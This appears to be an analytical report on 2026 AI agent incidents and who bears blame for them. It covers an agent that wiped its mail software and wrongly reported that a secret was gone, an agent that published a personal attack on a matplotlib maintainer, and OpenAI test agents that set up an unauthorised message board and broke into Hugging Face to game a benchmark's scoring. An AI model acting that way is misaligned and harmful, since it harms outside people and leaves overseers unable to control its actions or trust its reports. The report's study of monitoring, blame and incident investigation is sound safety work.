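Li also traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to agents with signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence for the sixth was mixed.

The 54.8% figure is probably less reliable than it looks, because automated agents can also post irregularly. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although many went less than a minute between actions. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for a human. That analysis included comments, whereas Li used only posts, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a prominent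 agent that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them less than five seconds after the previous one.

Technical faults can also disturb the rhythm. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled agents to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes, or 504 times a week. Each agent completed about 400 sessions a week, and the researchers restarted some failed sessions by hand. A restart changes the timing even though nobody has told the agent what to write.

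Li tested the method mainly by using a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook after a security breach. Operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand, so agents with attentive humans should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports Li's interpretation, but the shutdown itself could make an agent look irregular. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, well into the human-influenced range. The test is therefore partly circular unless the calculation left out that gap.

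Li's method can also miss human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. An operator can put propaganda in those files and let the schedule publish it for weeks. Li's method would class that agent as autonomous even though a human intended every one of its unattended posts.

Humans probably started most of the famous episodes, but nobody has a reliable figure for the platform as a whole. Identifying those humans is even harder. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. An agent's name on a post was therefore poor evidence of who wrote it.

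Conversations on Moltbook faded quickly, whether or not a human started them. Li measured how fast the character of a thread's content weakened as agents replied to one another, and found a half-life of 0.58 levels of reply in threads that humans had started and 0.72 in autonomous ones. At those rates, about 30% and 38% remain after one level. Harmful content also had few long chains of replies to spread through, since 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post.

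### Who was to blame for the deleted mail server?

In the case that Shapira and colleagues use to discuss blame, Shapira, who was not Ash's operator, emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password confidential. Ash then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. Under continued pressure, it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, and did so again when Ash asked for confirmation.

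Ash wiped the email software on its own machine, lost access to its mail, and reported success. The paper's discussion calls this the deletion of a mail server, but an outside provider hosted the mailbox, and both the mailbox and the secret survived. Chris Wendler, Ash's operator, had to reinstall the software.

The researchers ask who was at fault and list five candidates, without choosing between them. Comparing what each could control, what each knew and what each stood to gain makes the choice easier:

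| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who asked (Shapira) | Could have stopped asking or refused the reset | Knew the step was drastic, though perhaps not exactly what it would break | Wanted the email gone |
| The agent (Ash) | Ran the command and had milder options | Described the step as drastic but wrongly reported that the secret was gone | None |
| The operator (Wendler) | Could limit the agent's permissions and who could write to it | Did not know of the request, but knew that outsiders could reach the agent | Had the use of the agent |
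| OpenClaw's developers | Chose the default settings, which the researchers changed | Had warned against access by untrusted people | Wider use of their program |
| The model's developer (Moonshot AI) | Trained the model | Could expect some users to pressure it, but knew nothing of this setup | Probably fees for its use |

Shapira bears the most responsibility for the deletion itself, having pressed for it and confirmed it twice. Wendler is next, because the deletion required permissions that an operator could have withheld. In Braham and van Hees's terms, both were causal factors and both could have done otherwise. But neither deserves much blame, because Wendler had invited colleagues to attack the agents. A stranger who did what Shapira did in an ordinary office would have little excuse.

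The case against OpenClaw's developers is weaker than the paper's list suggests. The paper lists them for giving the agent unrestricted access to commands, but according to its own description of the setup, the researchers chose this by departing from the default settings. Moonshot AI's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Giving in to persistent pressure is a fault that a model's developer is best placed to correct, but one incident cannot show how often Kimi K2.5 gives in or whether a reasonable developer would have prevented it.

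Ash caused the loss, but it cannot pay for the repair, and a penalty would fall on its operator. Including Ash is also odd because the paper uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions.

Considering who benefits from the agent adds little in this case, but it would matter more if the person who made the request were an anonymous outsider. The operator and the model's developer would still be identifiable, and both gain from the agent's use, which is a reason to make them bear some of the cost even if neither is much to blame.

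The paper's first version concludes that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. That seems too pessimistic for the email case, where the logs record who asked and who confirmed, but it fits Ash's two background programs better. The outsider had asked for a file to be monitored, not for programs that would run forever, and Wendler had no part in the request. Wendler could have found both programs by listing what was running on the machine, but would have needed a reason to look. A time limit on every background program would have stopped them even if nobody knew they were running.

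## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, and its absent operator

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a volunteer programmer. Unlike the researchers in the laboratory trial, outsiders did not know who operated the agent and could not read its logs.

The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his figure of about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes enter the library, so anyone who can pressure a maintainer may be able to get bad code into a lot of other software.

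### A refused code change

On 10 February, the agent proposed a small change on GitHub to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change, and because he had set this task aside for beginners. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that describing the task took him longer than making the change would have.

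The agent then searched Shambaugh's contribution record and published an article of about 1,100 words on its own website that accused him of gatekeeping and hypocrisy. It posted a link under the closed proposal. In its log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent called this a "counterattack" and wrote that "Research is weaponizable". It also complained that Shambaugh had merged a 25% speed-up of his own but closed "my 36% speedup". Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, an archived copy of the proposal, attributes the 36% figure to the task description, and Shambaugh, not the agent, had run the tests behind it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having.

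An apology soon appeared on the agent's website, admitting that the response had "crossed a line" (Hoodline, 2026), but the article stayed online. By late on 11 February the agent was doing routine work again. Rathbun's *Afternoon Ops* (2026) describes looking for small fixes to make in two other scientific projects.

Nobody claimed the agent at first, although Shambaugh had invited its operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously and posted a statement on the agent's blog. Posting there showed that the person controlled the blog, but not that the statement was true.

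### How much the agent did alone

The best independent evidence comes from GitHub's public records, which Shambaugh used to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. It published the article eight hours into this period. Shambaugh considers this pattern of activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

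The GitHub records are good evidence that a program was doing the work, but they cover only what the agent did there, not what its operator told it. The operator could have ordered the article with a single message at any time. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that an operator could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. The article's style, factual errors and speed of production likewise suggest that an AI wrote it, but are weak evidence of who wanted it written.

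Much of the rest depends on the operator's word:

| Claim | Evidence apart from the operator's statement |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the article | Style, errors and speed |
| The agent ran day and night | GitHub's public records |
| The operator didn't order the article | A confused comment from the agent, which the operator could have influenced |
| The operator didn't read it before publication | None |
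| The operator usually sent only very short messages | None |
| The agent used models from several providers | None |
| The personality file is genuine | A partial copy on the agent's blog, which the operator also controlled |

The operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, this is an admission, but the surrounding sentences are all denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The operator also says that their only response to news of the backlash was "you should act more professional". The agent, however, quoted two other instructions from after the incident, to work out issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing. Its comment also implied that it had deployed itself, so it may have invented these instructions too.

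Nobody can now check the agent's records. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the machines the agent ran on and described its internal structure as "unrecoverable".

Even if the statement is entirely true, the operator did a lot to bring the article about. They told the agent to set up scheduled jobs for almost everything, to blog often and to document its dealings on GitHub. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* had already suggested, based on the style of the posts, that the agent had instructions to blog this way. The operator had therefore asked for roughly this kind of post about a refused proposal, though not for a personal attack. The agent gave the operator a chance to review its replies by reporting comments on its proposals, but the operator usually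 answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

### Who wrote the personality file?

The hostile tone may have come from a file called SOUL.md, which sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. Rathbun's version contained instructions to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" the agent. It also had an instruction not to be an "asshole", and none to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It used no tricks to get around the model's safety training.

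OpenClaw's default file already tells the agent to have opinions and to try to solve problems before asking for help. It also invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account on the AI developers' site Hugging Face, describes an agent that had kept most of the default text and added a short section on what it had learned. This is only one agent, but it shows that such edits can be minor.

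In Rathbun's file, the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelling of "amendment" in a line about free speech look like human writing. Other lines read more like AI writing. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The file included an instruction to notify the user of any edits, so either the agent ignored it, the operator missed or forgot the notice, or a human wrote the lines. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and could have picked up ideas there.

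Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Some of his evidence is weak. To support the possibility of a human pretending, he cites a study that he says attributed 54% of Moltbook's activity to humans posing as bots. This is apparently Li's study, which measured only how irregularly agents posted. He also argues that no operator seemed to be present because the article stayed online after the apology. But the operator says they were receiving messages about the backlash, so a better explanation is that they chose not to remove it.

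Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy changes little for the public, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is right about the danger to future victims, but the degree of autonomy matters more for blame. An operator who ordered the article set out to harm a named person, while one who never read it was careless. If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, some responsibility also falls on OpenClaw's developers, who invite such edits in the default file.

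### Six more days

The agent ran for six more days after the article appeared. The operator has not explained why, though Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in their "social experiment" to stop it. The agent kept submitting code and blogging, but Shambaugh knows of no further attacks. The harmful behaviour therefore didn't continue as the four actions in *Mind Viruses* did, but it could have. The agent's log listed plans to watch for Shambaugh's response and to document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights". If the agent had saved these plans to memory, a later session could have acted on them.

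The article continued to do harm without further action by the agent, and shutting down the agent would not have removed the page. By Shambaugh's informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog.

If the operator's account is true, nobody was watching when the agent published the article, but the operator soon learned of the reaction and could have taken the page down in minutes. From then on, the harm continued with the operator's knowledge, although nobody else knew who the operator was.

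### What each party could have known and stopped

The operator protected their personal data by giving the agent its own accounts and running it on an isolated virtual machine. They also switched between models from several providers, so that, in Shambaugh's words, "no one company had the full picture". This made the agent harder to trace, though perhaps not as hard as the quotation suggests.

| Party | What they could have known | What they could have stopped |
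|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's instructions, its files and, soon afterwards, the backlash | Publication without approval, the article's continued presence online, and the agent itself |
| Model providers | Whatever text the agent sent to their own models | The writing of the article, if the model had refused |
| OpenClaw's authors | That some operators would leave agents unattended, but nothing about this one | Self-editing by default, and publication without human approval |
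| GitHub | All the agent's public activity on its site, once someone reported it | The account and the website, but only after publication |

Using several providers would have hidden the agent's history from each of them, but it may not have hidden the attack. The provider whose model wrote the article probably received the personality file along with the research on Shambaugh, because OpenClaw loads that file in every session. A provider can't easily read every such exchange, so it relies mainly on the model to refuse. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse this kind of request on their own websites, but he doesn't report testing it, and a model might well write a complaint about discrimination. If an operator runs an open model at home, no provider is involved.

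GitHub was better placed than Matplotlib to respond, because it hosted the proposal, the comment and the website. Matplotlib could ban the account from its own project but could not remove the article. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, and deleting everything would have destroyed evidence. GitHub could probably have hidden the article and kept a copy.

OpenClaw's developers could not see what any particular user was doing, but they could choose safer defaults. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* notes that people can use OpenClaw without writing any code. The defaults are especially important because many of these operators will not know what to change. If OpenClaw had required human approval before an agent published anything about a named person, this operator would have had a reason to read the article, though they might still have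 approved it without looking.

### False quotations about the affair

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that even inaccurate content could enter "a persistent public record".

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it could not open the page. The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a slightly different explanation (Harrison Dupré, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*). He said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. The block could explain why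 the first tool failed, so both accounts may be partly right.

The second AI system, not Rathbun, produced these false quotations. They were a new error about the same event, and a human published them. The two systems were therefore linked less directly than if one agent had passed its output to the other. But the victim was the same, and this time the falsehood came from a reputable publication.

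Ars Technica responded much faster. It withdrew the story later that Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, though TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days later. On 15 February, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) admitted "a serious failure of our standards", and the editor apologised to Shambaugh. Edwards took full responsibility the same day and said his co-author was not to blame. He had lost his job by the end of the month.

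Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously after six days and apologised only conditionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

Shambaugh sees the Ars Technica episode as an example of trust and reputation working as they should. Readers knew whom to criticise, and the publisher had a reason to respond. Comparing it with the agent's case is a little unfair, because anyone could disprove the quotations by checking the blog, while the operator's role was much harder to establish. Accountability also depended on more than known names, since Ars Technica had readers to lose and Edwards had an employer, whereas a hobbyist with a known name might have ignored the complaints. The penalty itself may not have been fair, because although Edwards made the error, the story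 had two bylines and a publisher, and he seems to have borne most of the consequences.

### The agent's defence of its operator

The agent later posted a comment arguing that its operator bore less responsibility than people assumed. It said an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, whereas an employer can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate. It added that its operator had given guidance only after the attack, and that a boss who corrects an employee afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand".

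The first point is factually wrong, because an operator can withdraw an agent's permission to publish, require approval, rewrite its files, change its model or delete it. Rathbun's operator did delete it, more easily than most employers could dismiss someone. The second point is backwards, because a boss who urges restraint in advance has at least tried to prevent the harm. At most, the warning might show that the boss knew of the risk.

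The agent also wrote that it could act only within the parameters it was given. If anything, this is a reason to hold the operator more responsible, because an agent can't share the penalty as an employee who goes too far can. The operator's best defence is that they could not have predicted this particular article, the kind of case the responsibility gap describes. But they could have predicted that an agent with a combative personality and a blog would sooner or later publish something hostile, and they had told it not to ask before responding. That defence also doesn't cover the six days after they found out.

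### Should operators have to identify themselves?

Shambaugh wants rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. Without such rules, he argues, the pressures that keep people honest cannot work, because nobody knows whom to blame. He also worries that a malicious person who could once ruin a few lives could now harm thousands with a hundred agents.

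The main objection is that anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Programmers have long contributed to open-source projects under pseudonyms, and a person could have written the same article about Shambaugh anonymously, so it may seem odd to require more of someone who used an agent. One reason to do so is that a human author knows what they have published, while an operator may have dozens of agents publishing things nobody has read.

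Naming an operator publicly can also cause harm. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he did not want a "witch hunt". Going public had badly damaged his own privacy, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. If the operator's name had come out in the first week, strangers might have harassed the operator before anyone knew whether the operator had ordered the attack.

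A naming rule would also be easy to evade. Rathbun's account was openly labeled as an AI agent, which is partly why Shambaugh could refuse its code so quickly. If operators had to give their real names when they disclosed an agent, some would have their agents pose as humans instead. The rule would then mostly affect honest operators, and maintainers would find it harder to tell whether code came from a person or an agent.

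A reasonable compromise would let operators keep a pseudonym in public but require the site that hosts an agent's account to know who they are. The site would pass on complaints and disclose an operator's name only through a legal process. This would protect most operators from harassment, although a stolen register could expose them all at once. A contact address alone would not make a difference in a case like Rathbun's, because the operator already knew about the backlash and left the article up. They might have acted sooner if they had thought Shambaugh could identify them.

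## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Outsiders could not identify Rathbun's operator, but the agents in the second incident of 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The company was their developer, operator and deployer: it had trained their models, started the agents and was using them in its own research. Even so, OpenAI took about a week to discover that they had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

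The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI was testing an internal research model that it did not plan to release, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but many reached the internet and communicated with one another.

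In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, read some private data and copied four private code repositories.

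No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended weakness, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The harm was therefore unintended, and nobody at OpenAI was following what the agents did. For a few days, the people behind the attack were also unidentified. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already contacted the FBI but did not know who was responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

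### Why so many agents joined

The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent posted a request for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A single post could reach every agent that opened the board, whereas in *Mind Viruses* a carrier had to win over each new agent in a separate conversation.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the main phase quickly joined the attack. This figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority, perhaps 6% or less, used the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The 90% figure therefore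 describes agents that mostly had one of these unsolved tasks and plenty of time, and had already started cooperating, so it is not an estimate of how often agents in general would join an attack.

Wijk and colleagues also studied why agents joined by having an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their answers, or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were classified as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

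If the classifications are roughly right, most agents already had the aim of passing the test, which OpenAI had given them, and took only a plan and the means to carry it out from the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents adopting goals from one another. In one of its examples, an agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can have its own reason to cheat and still let others choose the victim. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

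The attack also depended on a false belief about how the test was scored. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

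This error spread much like the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted. It came from an authoritative source, and no agent could easily check it. Nobody had planted this error, though, and the paper was apparently accurate about its own version of the test.

### Did the aim outlive its first holders?

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and far more computing time left. The founder sent it a file of notes and plans. The successor then directed much of the work, sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

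The founder had also been the first to suggest looking for a way into Hugging Face. A different agent found working passwords the next day, and the successor was never one of the attack's main organisers. So the plan passed from the founder to other agents. The wider aim of beating the test may not have been passed on, because the successor had the same impossible task and might have tried to cheat without any notes.

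At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the last of the eleven that the investigators' AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended, but they suspect an outside process killed them. This almost certainly wasn't a response to the attack, since OpenAI did not yet know about it.

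The harm fell less sharply than the activity. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents took Hugging Face's database passwords about 15 hours after the mass stoppage and copied its source code nearly a day after it. The attack therefore continued after its coordinators had stopped. It ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, one of which posted that its stolen password no longer worked.

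Agents had used an earlier message board since May. OpenAI erased it on 6 July as a side effect of rebuilding the service that hosted it, but the agents had a new one two days later. The research model had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. By then, the tendency to build such boards was probably in the model's weights, which deleting messages does not change.

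On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own systems. The later agents had played no part in the Hugging Face attack and had their own test to pass.

OpenAI also unknowingly added to the attack by launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Many of these agents found the board, and without them the attack would have been smaller and might have ended sooner. Starting on 19 July, OpenAI halted the tests, disabled the board and shut down the research model, after which the activity stopped.

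### The human decisions behind it

OpenAI's own account identifies several points at which people could have chosen differently.

| Decision or omission | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Setting tasks that might have no solution | None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Reducing safeguards | It switched off the filters used in its products, to measure the models' full abilities |
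| Allowing very long attempts | Some agents could reason for far longer than its products allow, and these were more likely to use the board |
| Training for persistence and teamwork | Training also sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication |
| Leaving the agents' reasoning unmonitored | Monitors that it used on other work were not running on these tests |
| Carrying on after warnings | A team saw agents using a board in late May, and on 27 June on-call staff advised that a test run need not stop |

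Testing without filters is one of the more defensible choices, since a firm can't find out what a model is capable of if filters block its attempts. But it leaves isolation and monitoring as the only safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could cut attempts to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings were made with hindsight, and OpenAI had tuned the monitors to look for this kind of behaviour.

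The scale of the test made a rare event likely. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and all of them could use the same board. A trial with a few dozen agents would probably have missed the problem.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. Staff had traced a security alert to agents that were using an improvised board and probing OpenAI's network. By 5 July, investigators also knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not realize that the board existed or what it meant.

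This is Thompson's problem of many hands inside a single firm, because some employees knew about the board and others had the authority to stop the tests. The case also weakens any appeal to the responsibility gap, because OpenAI had watched its agents break out of their limits for more than a month, even though it could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

### What OpenAI accepted and what others demanded

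OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot", showing that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human directed the attack, but this description draws attention away from the human decisions in the table.

The changes OpenAI announced address most of those decisions. It locked away the research model and now requires monitoring of the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop and report a broken task. The most useful change may be a new rule that staff should pause any activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, those who want to continue must justify doing so, although this only helps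 if someone classes the alert as severe.

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it to publish the full records of the agents' activity and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. "It deserves an unprecedented response," he wrote in a post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He later told Fortune (2026) that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The computing power would be unusual compensation because it would benefit Hugging Face's users as well as the company.

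Public authorities moved more slowly but have more power. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general demanded information under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice followed with a subpoena, reported in November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The European Commission reportedly plans an investigation too.

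At least two lawsuits have also been filed. The first seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the grounds that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California filed the second on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Other firms have had similar trouble, and Anthropic found three cases of its own when it checked, so OpenAI may have a fair complaint about who gets sued. But that complaint does not address the claim that its safeguards were inadequate.

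Bonta's argument is easier to make because it concerns what people at OpenAI did, and OpenAI has already published much of the evidence. A criminal case would be harder because, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, hacking is a crime only if done knowingly. The agents recorded that they were attacking a real company without permission, but no human at OpenAI seems to have known.

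### An inquiry on agreed terms

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven questions that both sides had agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

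The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why. They left out the questions that bear most on blame: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the warnings, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies would help. The table of human decisions therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

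The investigators pressed hard for better data within their limits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 80 selected records of individual agents. By the second visit they had about 285 records, but these contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. The third visit brought the total to about 1,300. To test this larger set, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and could identify the probable author of 99. If the inquiry had ended after two days, it would have missed most of the evidence, and only OpenAI could decide to extend it.

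The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to catch, and it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. About 7% of the records also contained small entries that agents had falsified as experiments.

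This affects some findings more than others. The number of messages, the growth of the board and the fall in activity on 12 July rest on data that can be checked by other methods. The agents' motives are less certain, and so is the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because a biased reader could easily miss such attempts. A second reading of a sample by another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

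### Should such investigations be routine?

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents like this one and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. It says investigators should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. An earlier METR report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

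By that standard, the OpenAI inquiry was only a first step. The investigators interviewed staff but could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. This precaution was sensible, but it prevented the most direct test of why the agents behaved as they did. Future investigators would probably need a secure place to run a dangerous model.

The main objection to METR's proposal is that it relies on the companies' consent. METR acknowledges in a footnote to the report that its work depends on good relations with AI developers, and that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Companies might also record fewer incidents if each entry could lead to an investigation.

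Full publication, which Delangue has demanded, would avoid this dependence because anyone could check the investigators' work. But the records contain attack methods and possibly private data, so OpenAI would have to redact much of them first, and readers would again have to trust its choices. State attorneys general can demand documents without a company's consent, but they may lack the expertise to interpret millions of words of agents' reasoning. It would probably be better for technical investigators to work for a public body that can compel access and set the questions itself.

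## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

The records of the Hugging Face attack were too long for the investigators to read themselves, and the AI model that read them made errors. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well models can find which agent caused a failure and at which step, a task they call failure attribution. They have mostly used simpler cases, in which a small team of agents gets a question wrong.

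*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating the search for the agent and step that caused a failure, and introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and have up to 130 steps.

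Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each log, roughly the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a log. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

### How often models find the right step

GPT-4o searched the logs for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The best results, from different methods, were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, but it found the right step only 8.7% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing (11.6%). On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero for finding the step.

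Later methods mostly organise the log before a model judges it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the wrong answer through the steps that supplied its information. They choose up to four suspect steps and ask a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, give the model full details of the steps linked to the final answer by a handover or by a shared name or number, and a short outline of the rest. They also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 much longer logs from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In a typical LongRCA log, the decisive error comes 48 steps before the end.

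| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step | Was the model given the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | Best of the three 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% | In half the tests |
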